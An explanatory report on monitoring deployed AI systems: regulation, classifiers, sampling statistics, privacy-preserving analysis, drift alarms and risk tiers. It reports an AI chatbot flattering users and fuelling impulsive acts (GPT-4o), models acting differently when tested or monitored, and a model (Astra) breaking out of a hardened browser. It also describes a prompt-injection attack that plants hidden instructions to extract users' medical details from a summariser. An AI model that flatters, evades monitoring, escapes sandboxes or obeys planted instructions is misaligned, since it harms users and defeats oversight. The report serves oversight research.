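# Post-deployment monitoring and tiered risk management for AI systems

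## What is post-deployment monitoring, and why is testing before release not enough?

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting evidence about an AI system's behaviour, uses and effects after its release, and acting on that evidence. An AI system here is a product or service, such as a chatbot or a hiring tool, that runs on one or more models. Engineers monitored ordinary software long before modern AI, but AI systems add two difficulties: the same input can produce different outputs, and nobody can list in advance everything the public will ask for.

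Definitions of post-deployment monitoring vary in breadth. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts any type of measurement as monitoring, continuous or not, once a system is in at least partial operation. EU law calls the practice post-market monitoring and assigns it to the provider, the organisation that develops a system and places it on the market under its own name. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, it covers everything providers do to collect and review experience from the use of their systems, so as to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. A company that logs every conversation but gives nobody the authority to switch a feature off meets NIST's definition without serving the EU definition's purpose of prompting action. *How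 Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic failures, similarly warns that detecting a hazard without the power to intervene may leave it in place.

Monitoring overlaps with pre-release evaluation, incident response and auditing. Pre-release evaluation tests a system under conditions the tester chooses, while monitoring covers the conditions users create. Incident response starts after something has gone wrong and consists of containing the damage and repairing the cause; monitoring is one way responders find out about the problem. Auditing is harder to separate from monitoring. In an audit, someone, often an outsider, usually examines a system or a company against a stated standard, and much of the evidence comes from monitoring records. But people use the terms loosely. Participants in NIST's workshops asked what the difference was, and *Towards Auditing AI Systems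 in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses "auditing" for continuous oversight of deployed systems, which most other writers would call monitoring.

Much of the legal background comes from two EU laws. The first, the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022, regulates online intermediaries. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as very large platforms or search engines. Providers of these services must assess the systemic risks that arise from how the services are designed, function and are used, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). The law has applied to these services since August 2023 and to most smaller platforms since February 2024 (European Commission, 2025).

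The AI Act, in force since 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many different products. According to the European Commission's timeline, enforcement of the rules for these models began on 2 August 2026, and the first rules for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027. The Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but ties it to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, whereas the DSA ties it to the design and use of large services.

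### From the model to the user

A product may pass through several organisations before anyone uses it. For example, the language-learning app Duolingo Max is built on GPT-4, and OpenAI is the provider of that model. Duolingo is the downstream provider, a company that builds its own AI system on another company's model. (The AI Act's wording also covers a company that builds on its own model.) A language school that gave the app to its pupils would be a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. A learner who subscribes at home is a user, because the Act's definition of deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

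Each party involved in an AI application sees a different part of what happens after release. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) uses Duolingo Max as one of its examples and points out that the application's developer receives users' data directly. The host, which runs the model and gives applications access to it (as OpenAI does for its own models), processes the same data. But application developers and their users often expect privacy from the host, so it may analyse the data only in anonymised form. Neither company would know whether pupils at a school using the application had started failing their oral exams.

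Other products have longer or shorter chains. Microsoft hosts Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, on its Azure servers, which puts another firm between the model's developer and the applications. OpenAI is the developer, host and application provider for ChatGPT, so it holds most of the record. Anyone with enough hardware can run a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public, so there may be no central host with anything to inspect.

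In healthcare, the work already splits this way. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) assigns software stability and drift to the developer, and the safety of clinical workflows to the hospital or other organisation that adopts the tool. It also warns that data silos may keep the two from combining what they know.

### What changes at release

Testing before release is not enough because the results often fail to predict how a model behaves in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with input from over 100 experts, calls this difference the evaluation gap. It cites an experiment in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on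 benchmarks as more reliable models. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so a good result may show only how a model behaves when tested.

Even a perfect test would go out of date, because release changes the risk. One reason is that people start using the system in new ways. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. A chatbot that flatters someone about a poem does little harm, but the same flattery about a plan to leave a marriage could do more, and a test set full of poems would not reveal that risk.

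Added tools can have a similar effect without any change to the model. Suppose a provider tests a model that only returns text, and a downstream provider then connects it to a web browser. The weights are identical, but the system can now fetch pages and fill in forms. Stein and colleagues note that such combinations expand capabilities in unpredictable ways, and they suggest that governments ask application developers how much their products use tools such as web browsers. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue that methods for foreseeing misuse remain immature partly because what the most advanced systems can do depends on prompting, tools and other surrounding software.

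Updates to a released model can also introduce faults that testing doesn't prevent. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. After monitoring early use for two days, OpenAI concluded on Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, may have combined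 to cause the fault, although each had looked beneficial alone.

This is good evidence that monitoring works, but weaker evidence that testing before release could not have caught the problem. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no test for it in its release process. Such a test might well have stopped the launch.

A system's performance can also decline without any change to the system itself, because the data it receives drifts away from the data it was trained on. Vadlamani and colleagues note that in physical machines controlled by AI, this drift can lead to collisions with obstacles. Drift is harder to notice in a text system, because someone has to know the right answers to see that the system's answers are getting worse. Rao and colleagues report that after release, the right answers are often late, expensive to obtain or never available.

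The last kind of risk can't be seen in any single conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, partly to find exchanges that could lead a user to form distorted beliefs about reality. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but at an assumed 100 million conversations a day, there would be about 76,000 of them daily. At that rate, a tester who read 300 random transcripts would have roughly a four in five chance of finding none.

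These figures count conversations with the potential to distort beliefs, because the researchers could seldom observe what users went on to think or do. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs got more thumbs-up ratings than average. This is arguably the more awkward finding for monitoring, because approval ratings are among the easiest signals for a company to collect, and here they were misleading, as they may have been in the GPT-4o update.

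Testing before release is still necessary. Monitoring usually finds a harm only after someone has suffered it, and some releases cannot be reversed. One participant in the NIST workshops described open-weight models as "impossible to retract". Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards before launch because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices develop biological weapons. Monitoring users would be an unacceptable way to find out whether it did. Testing and monitoring are most useful when the findings of one inform the other. For example, OpenAI added sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations in response to its sycophantic update.

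### What there is to monitor

Stein and colleagues sort the evidence into three kinds, roughly by who in the chain holds it:

- **Model integration and usage:** which applications contain a model, in which sectors and regions, and how heavily people use them. Hosts usually hold this. Surveys can fill in part of it, such as the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses' AI use.
- **Application usage:** what people do with a particular product, as shown by its logs, user feedback or field tests. Application developers usually hold this.
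- **Impacts and incidents:** effects on people and society, including adverse events and near misses (events that could have become serious but did not). This comes from incident reports, surveys of affected people and indicators such as employment rates.

They mainly argue that these kinds of evidence are much more useful when combined. For example, an employer that uses software to screen job applications may see nothing odd in its own rejections. Integration data could show that many employers rely on the same few systems, usage data that those systems do most of the screening, and incident data that certain applicants are repeatedly rejected. Only the combined data would show that a person wrongly rejected by one employer's software is likely to be wrongly rejected elsewhere. They cite medicine as a precedent, where the US Food and Drug Administration links individual doctors' observations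 to effects across the population, and can then require a new warning label or remove a drug from the market. Their position paper argues for governments to take a leading role, but does not test whether linking the evidence would work as well for AI.

NIST's March 2026 report sorts post-deployment monitoring into six categories, based on the question the monitoring is meant to answer. Each category has its own difficulties.

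| Category | Question | One difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Reliable answers to compare its outputs with are scarce |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs lie scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Pop-up surveys attract mostly unhappy users |
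| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and policies? | Rules change and differ between countries |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Harm that is spread over thousands of people may appear in no incident report |

NIST's scheme covers only the system and whatever interacts with it directly, so it leaves out the broad economic and social indicators that Stein and colleagues include. An organisation could monitor all six NIST categories and still learn little about AI's effect on employment.

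The categories came from practitioners' accounts. NIST's staff began with 23 papers, a collection they later expanded to 87, and held three workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 federal employees, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 participants from companies, universities and other organisations. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team revised its draft categories after participants criticised them. This method is a sensible way to learn what troubles people in the field, but it cannot show how common each problem is or which monitoring techniques work. The literature search also stopped in June 2025, so the review contains nothing on systems from the following year.

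Its central finding is that best practices, validated methods and shared terms are all still "nascent". Vadlamani and colleagues, for example, use the same six categories but call them types of audit. The lack of agreed methods is a bigger problem, because two competent observers can study the same system and reach opposite conclusions. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that the tool had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, meaning that it more often wrongly marked them as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated across groups, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both sides used the same data, and more monitoring would not have settled which standard of fairness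 the tool had to meet. With general-purpose systems, it is even less clear where to start. One workshop participant told NIST that it is often "unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and others did not know what was supposed to happen after someone found an anomaly.

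## How does a provider detect harm in a service it runs?

A company that runs its own chatbot can record every message that passes through its servers, so it is well placed to notice misuse and malfunction there, though not in other companies' products built on its model. Typically, the company first logs conversations and scans them with automatic classifiers, and staff then read some of the flagged ones. It also checks random samples, groups similar conversations to find unexpected uses, collects users' reports and repeats its tests. If it finds harm, it can restrict a feature, ban an account or go back to an earlier model. Much of the public evidence about this process concerns Anthropic's chatbot Claude and comes from Anthropic itself.

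### Logs and classifiers

Providers keep logs because some misuse is visible only across many messages. For example, a thief who uses a company's stolen login may send requests that each look ordinary. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), such theft is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. But some business customers want Anthropic to retain none of their data, so the company plans to keep the logs in cloud storage that the customer controls. For consumer accounts, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) explains that the company may use flagged conversations to train its safeguard models, and that it stores a whole conversation for up to five years if the user rates it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Privacy law limits what a provider may log and how long it may keep the logs.

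A classifier is a model that scores a conversation for signs of a particular problem, such as fraud or sexual content. To find known images of child abuse, providers can use a simpler method called hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of the known images. Anthropic (2025) reported 613 pieces of content to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2025 and described using only hash matching. Anthropic (2026) reported 5,005 for the second half and described using classifiers as well. The eightfold rise may therefore be due as much to better detection as to more abuse.

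Classifiers raise false alarms and miss real problems. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper about Anthropic's tool for grouping similar conversations, compared the company's classifiers with a separate model that rated each conversation's harmfulness from 1 to 5. Across groups of conversations, the two measures had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The classifiers often flagged job applications, security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

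The researchers treated the second model's ratings as correct, so this comparison could not reveal harms that both models missed. Claude may also have refused the request in a missed conversation, so the user did not necessarily get what they wanted.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the harm is rare. Suppose a provider handles 1 billion conversations, of which one in a million is harmful. Its classifier flags 95% of the harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate), which produces 950 true alarms and about 1 million false ones. If the provider adds a second filter that keeps 99% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 940 true alarms and 10,000 false ones remain.

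| Stage | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 950 | about 1,000,000 | about 0.095% |
| Kept by the second filter | about 940 | about 10,000 | about 8.6% |

A classifier's precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. If *p* is the frequency of harm, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate, precision is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When harm is this rare, sensitivity hardly affects precision. Even a classifier that caught all 1,000 harmful conversations would have a precision of about 0.1%. Reducing the false-positive rate a hundredfold would help about as much as the second filter does.

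The second filter processes only about a million conversations instead of a billion, so the provider can use a larger and slower model. But the calculation assumes that this model does not repeat the first one's mistakes. If monster statistics trigger false alarms in both, the second filter might keep 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, and precision would drop to about 0.9%.

After both filters, about 10,900 conversations remain. At two minutes each, one person would need about nine working weeks to read them. Banning every flagged user automatically would be much quicker, but it would punish users for more than ten innocent conversations for every harmful one. At this level of precision, an alarm justifies little more than a closer look.

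Judging whole accounts rather than single conversations can help. If one account held 50 of the harmful conversations, the classifier would flag about 47 of them, compared with an average of 0.05 in a harmless account of the same size. The advantage shrinks if false alarms also cluster in one account, as they would for someone who plays Dungeons & Dragons every evening.

According to Tamkin and colleagues, a small number of authorised staff at Anthropic read flagged conversations in a secure environment. The field has not settled how much to rely on automation, and Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question.

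### How large a random sample has to be

To find harms that its classifiers missed, a provider needs to review a random sample of all conversations, not just the flagged ones. For rare harms, the sample has to be very large. If a harm occurs with frequency *p*, the chance that *n* random conversations contain no example is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, a result known as the rule of three. For a harm that occurs in one in a million conversations, the provider must therefore check about 3 million to have a 95% chance of including at least one example, and the reviewer still has to recognise it.

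By the same rule, a provider that checks 250,000 random conversations and finds no example of a harm can be 95% confident only that the harm occurs in fewer than about 12 in a million conversations. A billion conversations could still include up to about 12,000 cases.

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports on a sample of this size, taken over one week. About 0.002% of conversations contained requests that broke the company's election rules. If that percentage refers to the whole sample, it represents about five conversations, and sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be as low as a third of the estimate or more than double it. The sample shows that detected violations were rare, but it is too small to show reliably whether they were becoming more common.

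Providers can find harm with fewer conversations by sampling from categories where they expect it. If one conversation in a thousand within a category is harmful, a random sample of 3,000 from that category will very likely include at least one. In October 2024, when Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, it used Claude to pick out conversations involving that ability and studied a large sample of them. However, such a sample provides no evidence about harms outside the chosen category.

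### Finding uses that nobody listed

A classifier looks for problems that somebody has already thought of, and Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Anthropic built Clio partly to find problems that nobody had thought of. A model first briefly describes an attribute of each conversation, such as the task the user wants done, and leaves out private details. Software converts the descriptions into numerical representations of their meaning and clusters similar ones. Another model then gives each cluster a title and summary, and Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse. To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes summaries that contain private information. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

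When Tamkin and colleagues applied Clio to a million conversations, web and mobile development was the largest category, at over 10%. The clusters that helped reveal coordinated accounts were more useful for safety. In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them. Another cluster led investigators to accounts that used the same elaborate prompt to obtain sexual role-play.

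For this safety work, Anthropic turns off two of Clio's privacy protections, the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace the results to individual accounts. Without these exceptions, the company could see abuse but could not stop it.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a manual check, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description. These are good results for identifying topics, but Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that nobody validated the tool in that paper for judging Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. It also warns that cluster labels tend to exaggerate harm. For instance, a label may describe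 ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". This happens partly because the prompt for writing labels favours clear descriptions of harmful behaviour, and partly because a model asked to find a fault in every conversation will find one.

Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026 and published the results of a pilot with outside researchers. According to Anthropic, groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves.

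The pilot also showed that mistakes in the analysis are hard to notice when nobody may read the conversations. The results depend heavily on how a researcher words the question. The researchers could rehearse on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic removed one question from Oxford's results because it suspected that faulty wording had distorted them. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. For measuring how common something is, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories and using the open-ended clusters only to understand what each category contains.

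Fixed questions let a provider follow changes over time. In the October study, 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's consumer service were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the figure was over 5% on Election Day. It also found that people were much more likely to ask for help choosing in low-profile contests, such as judicial races. A provider could use that finding to decide which contests to test before the next election.

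### Can usage summaries leak private information?

Clio protects privacy with layers of software that usually work but offer no mathematical guarantee. In an early audit of 5,000 conversations, Anthropic found no private information in the final clusters. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests a deliberate attack on the system, in which an imagined attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's illness. The attacker submits many conversations containing those details, along with hidden instructions telling the summarising model to reveal medical information. The attacker plants one conversation fewer than the minimum cluster size, so the cluster survives only if the target's conversation joins it.

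On a local copy of Clio, this attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the target conversations, and what it extracted was almost always correct. The targets were artificial medical chats mixed with real chats from WildChat. The attack succeeded less often when the system analysed more conversations, such as 100,000.

Anthropic had commissioned its own audit, in which specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. But Anthropic's threat model assumes an outsider who works only from published material. The company thinks it would be impractical for an attacker to plant conversations, because the attacker would not know the sampling period and few of the conversations would survive random selection. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, might learn a study's details in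 advance. The two findings are compatible, since the design can protect users against the attempts Anthropic commissioned and still fail against a stronger attacker.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Google, instead uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any result. It adds random noise when it clusters conversations and counts each cluster's keywords, and a model then writes summaries from the released keywords without seeing the conversations. In the researchers' tests, it resisted a privacy attack better than a pipeline modelled on Clio and still produced meaningful summaries.

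*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes how Google has since applied Urania to requests for its image tool Nano Banana without anyone viewing the images or conversations. Another system with the same type of guarantee, *SHIP* (2026), starts from questions that analysts set in advance, such as which medical tests doctors suggest for which symptoms. However, *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) points out that Urania's formal guarantee is for a single conversation, and a person who contributes many conversations can influence the results more.

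Differential privacy also keeps the output from revealing a single dangerous conversation, because it is designed to limit how much any one conversation can affect that output. Clio similarly looks for patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. A provider that adopts either tool still needs classifiers and people who can read what the classifiers flag.

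### User reports and repeated tests

User reports can reveal problems that no classifier covers. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes user reporting as working alongside the company's own detection. In a private chat, however, often only the user sees the reply. Someone using a chatbot to plan a fraud has no reason to report it, and someone who believes a false answer may not know there is anything to report. The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of how much harm occurs.

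In live conversations, a rise in errors might only mean that people have started asking harder questions. Repeated evaluations avoid this problem because the provider chooses the questions. If it gives the service the same test every week, a change in the score points to a change in the system. Anthropic's update on election safeguards describes both measuring how Claude handles election-related risks and running classifiers on real conversations. A provider still has to add cases from its monitoring to the test as use changes.

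### Alarms that stay valid under constant checking

A provider that checks its error rate every day will eventually see a bad result by chance. If a statistical test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, running it on fresh data every day for 30 days gives about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a method that limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often the provider checks. The method also ignores changes in the data that do not substantially worsen the system's performance.

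The method needs correct answers to compare with the system's outputs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number needed by having another model judge most of the outputs and using a few known answers to correct the judge's bias. Suppose the judge finds errors in 8% of 1,000 answers. On 50 other answers that people have checked, the judge finds errors in 10% and the people find them in 12%. The judge's rate was two percentage points too low on those 50, so adding two points to the 8% gives a corrected estimate of 10%.

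The monitor then calculates a cautious lower limit for the average error rate since release and a cautious upper limit for the error rate under normal conditions. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a tolerance the provider has chosen. A poor judge delays the alarm but does not increase the permitted chance of a false one.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three tasks:

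- **Image recognition:** They gradually added noise to the images. The true error rate passed the limit at step 600, and the new method raised an alarm at about step 760. The older method, which uses only known answers, took until about step 800. A method with no known answers raised no alarm during the test.
- **Question answering by a language model:** They introduced questions that the model could not answer. The error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530 for the new and older methods.
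- **Telecommunications:** They also monitored a system that corrects distortion in transmitted signals.

The gain over the older method was modest. Each step contained 16 items, so in the question-answering test the model handled about 3,500 more questions after passing the limit before the alarm went off. A stronger judge, GPT-4.1, brought the alarm forward to about step 450. The main experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run. Many providers would find that too high, and a stricter setting would slow detection further.

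Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since release, because months of good performance can hide a bad week. The method is suited to detecting lasting declines in common tasks, but it would be little use against a one-in-a-million harm, which hardly affects an average.

This kind of alarm also does not identify the cause. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a model that estimates how much of a system's risk comes from its data, its hardware and its models or algorithms. They define risk as expected harm, the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. CENTRY predicts how the system and its surroundings will interact, compares the prediction with what happens, and updates its estimates. It separates quick, ordinary variation from slow changes that may signal a lasting problem. If a chatbot's medical answers got worse, prediction-powered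 monitoring could establish that the error rate had passed its limit, while CENTRY would estimate which to check first: the data, the hardware or the model. CENTRY could then adjust the use of the suspect component.

This would save engineers time if the estimates were right, but the same bad behaviour can have several explanations, and Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that behaviour alone may not identify the source. The basic version of CENTRY also has no separate place for external tools or human oversight, although users could add them. Banerjee and Raju support CENTRY with an illustrative example and mathematical guarantees that hold under stated assumptions. This is much weaker evidence of practical value than the experiments on prediction-powered monitoring, even though those experiments used simulated declines.

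### Responding to what monitoring finds

The mildest response is to restrict what the system will do. A provider can block a type of request or give the user a less capable service, but this may also hurt harmless users, who cannot complain about a restriction they do not notice. Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to tell users when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

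Banning accounts is more severe. Anthropic's own figures cover 2025. The figures for early 2026 come from 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a Chinese press report on the company's July update.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
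| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The low success rate of appeals could mean that most of the bans were correct, though the Chinese report treats it as a sign that appeals are almost pointless. The rise in that rate from about 3% to over 10% is more worrying because it may mean that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, though a more generous appeals process would also raise the rate. The number of wrongful bans is unknown because some innocent users never appeal. The number of bans doesn't measure harm either, because Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from unsupported countries.

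A provider may respond to organised misuse with more than a ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and attempts at biological misuse. Anthropic used the cases to improve its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared information with authorities and other companies. It chose cases that were notable or new, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such operations are.

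If the fault lies in the model, the provider can restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. It can also withdraw a model altogether, either by choice or because a government orders it to. In June 2026, Anthropic shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of a government order (Crosman, 2026, *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*). The government cited a risk that users could bypass the models' safeguards, but Anthropic considered that risk minimal.

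Providers seldom publish evidence that a response worked. One exception concerns covert distillation, in which another developer copies a model's abilities by collecting its outputs on a large scale, often through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new defences cut the amount of data taken by about 90 to 99%. Anthropic describes the evidence as early, and any such estimate is hard to check because it may leave out campaigns that were never detected.

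## How can monitoring be matched to the level of risk?

No provider can examine every conversation closely, so regulators and companies sort AI systems or models into risk tiers. A risk tier is a predefined level that determines which duties or safeguards apply, or how intensive monitoring should be. The field has not agreed that monitoring should work this way. Participants in NIST's workshops asked whether it should be "risk-based, or tailored to the use case", and Rao and colleagues list this as an open question.

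Matching monitoring to risk depends largely on what the tiers measure. Lawmakers, researchers and companies have used or proposed five bases for tiers: a system's intended use, a model's capability, the computing power used to train it, its number of users and the incidents it has caused. These can put the same chatbot in quite different tiers.

### Intended use

The AI Act sorts systems mainly by their purpose, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels of risk. The Act bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. High-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications and rating people's credit. Limited-risk systems are mainly subject to transparency rules. For example, chatbots have had to tell users they are talking to an AI system since 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).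 All other systems count as minimal risk.

For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act divides monitoring between the provider and the deployer. Under Article 72, the provider must set up a post-market monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks, and must follow a written plan. It must collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 26, the deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and pass relevant findings to the provider. If the deployer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

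Suppose a school uses software to score exams. The provider might plan to compare a sample of the scores with teachers' marks every term, and the school would supply those marks and report odd results. But the school's duty is to monitor according to the provider's instructions, so vague instructions would weaken the monitoring. Mondaq's *Monitoring AI Systems in Production* also notes that the law makes monitoring compulsory while NIST has found no validated methods for it. So a provider could write a plan that satisfies Article 72 without knowing whether it would catch a failure.

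These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for stand-alone systems in fields such as education and employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems inside products already covered by EU safety law have until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the delay covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, which contains Article 26. Article 72 is in a later chapter, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect before the same dates.

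Systems already on the market by then can stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly, which rewards companies for releasing early. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows a final deadline in 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

Intended use is a good guide to how serious a system's failure at its assigned job would be, but it doesn't reliably predict how many people the failure will reach or what people will do with a general-purpose system. For example, a teacher can paste thirty essays into a general chatbot and ask for marks, although the provider never offered it for that purpose. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that repurposes a system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties, so the school might become responsible for monitoring a chatbot whose logs it cannot see.

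The provider also has considerable control over a system's tier, because the Act defines the system's intended purpose by the provider's own instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company could market an exam-scoring tool as a study aid and leave schools to find out that it can score exams. A provider may also decide for itself that a system in a listed field poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

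### Capability

Companies that develop the most advanced models sort them by the worst harm they could help cause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, so OpenAI requires safeguards before release. If a model has Critical capability, meaning it could open unprecedented routes to such harm, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

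Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels of laboratories. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) describes measures under this policy to stop models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it was uncertain whether the model needed that level and could not rule it out.

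OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 6 August 2026 the company concluded it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the threshold for Critical cyber capability. That threshold includes finding and exploiting unknown security flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent (where the model takes actions rather than just answering), including during training and testing. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and alert a security team, which can interrupt risky activity.

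By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did far better on that test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

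OpenAI changed its monitoring in response to the higher tier. With earlier models, it relied on trained refusals, classifiers and later investigation of suspicious accounts. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra was released on 3 September, OpenAI now also monitors for unauthorised actions by the model itself whenever the model uses tools, at "significant compute cost". Its monitoring systems also take more context into account for users it considers high-risk.

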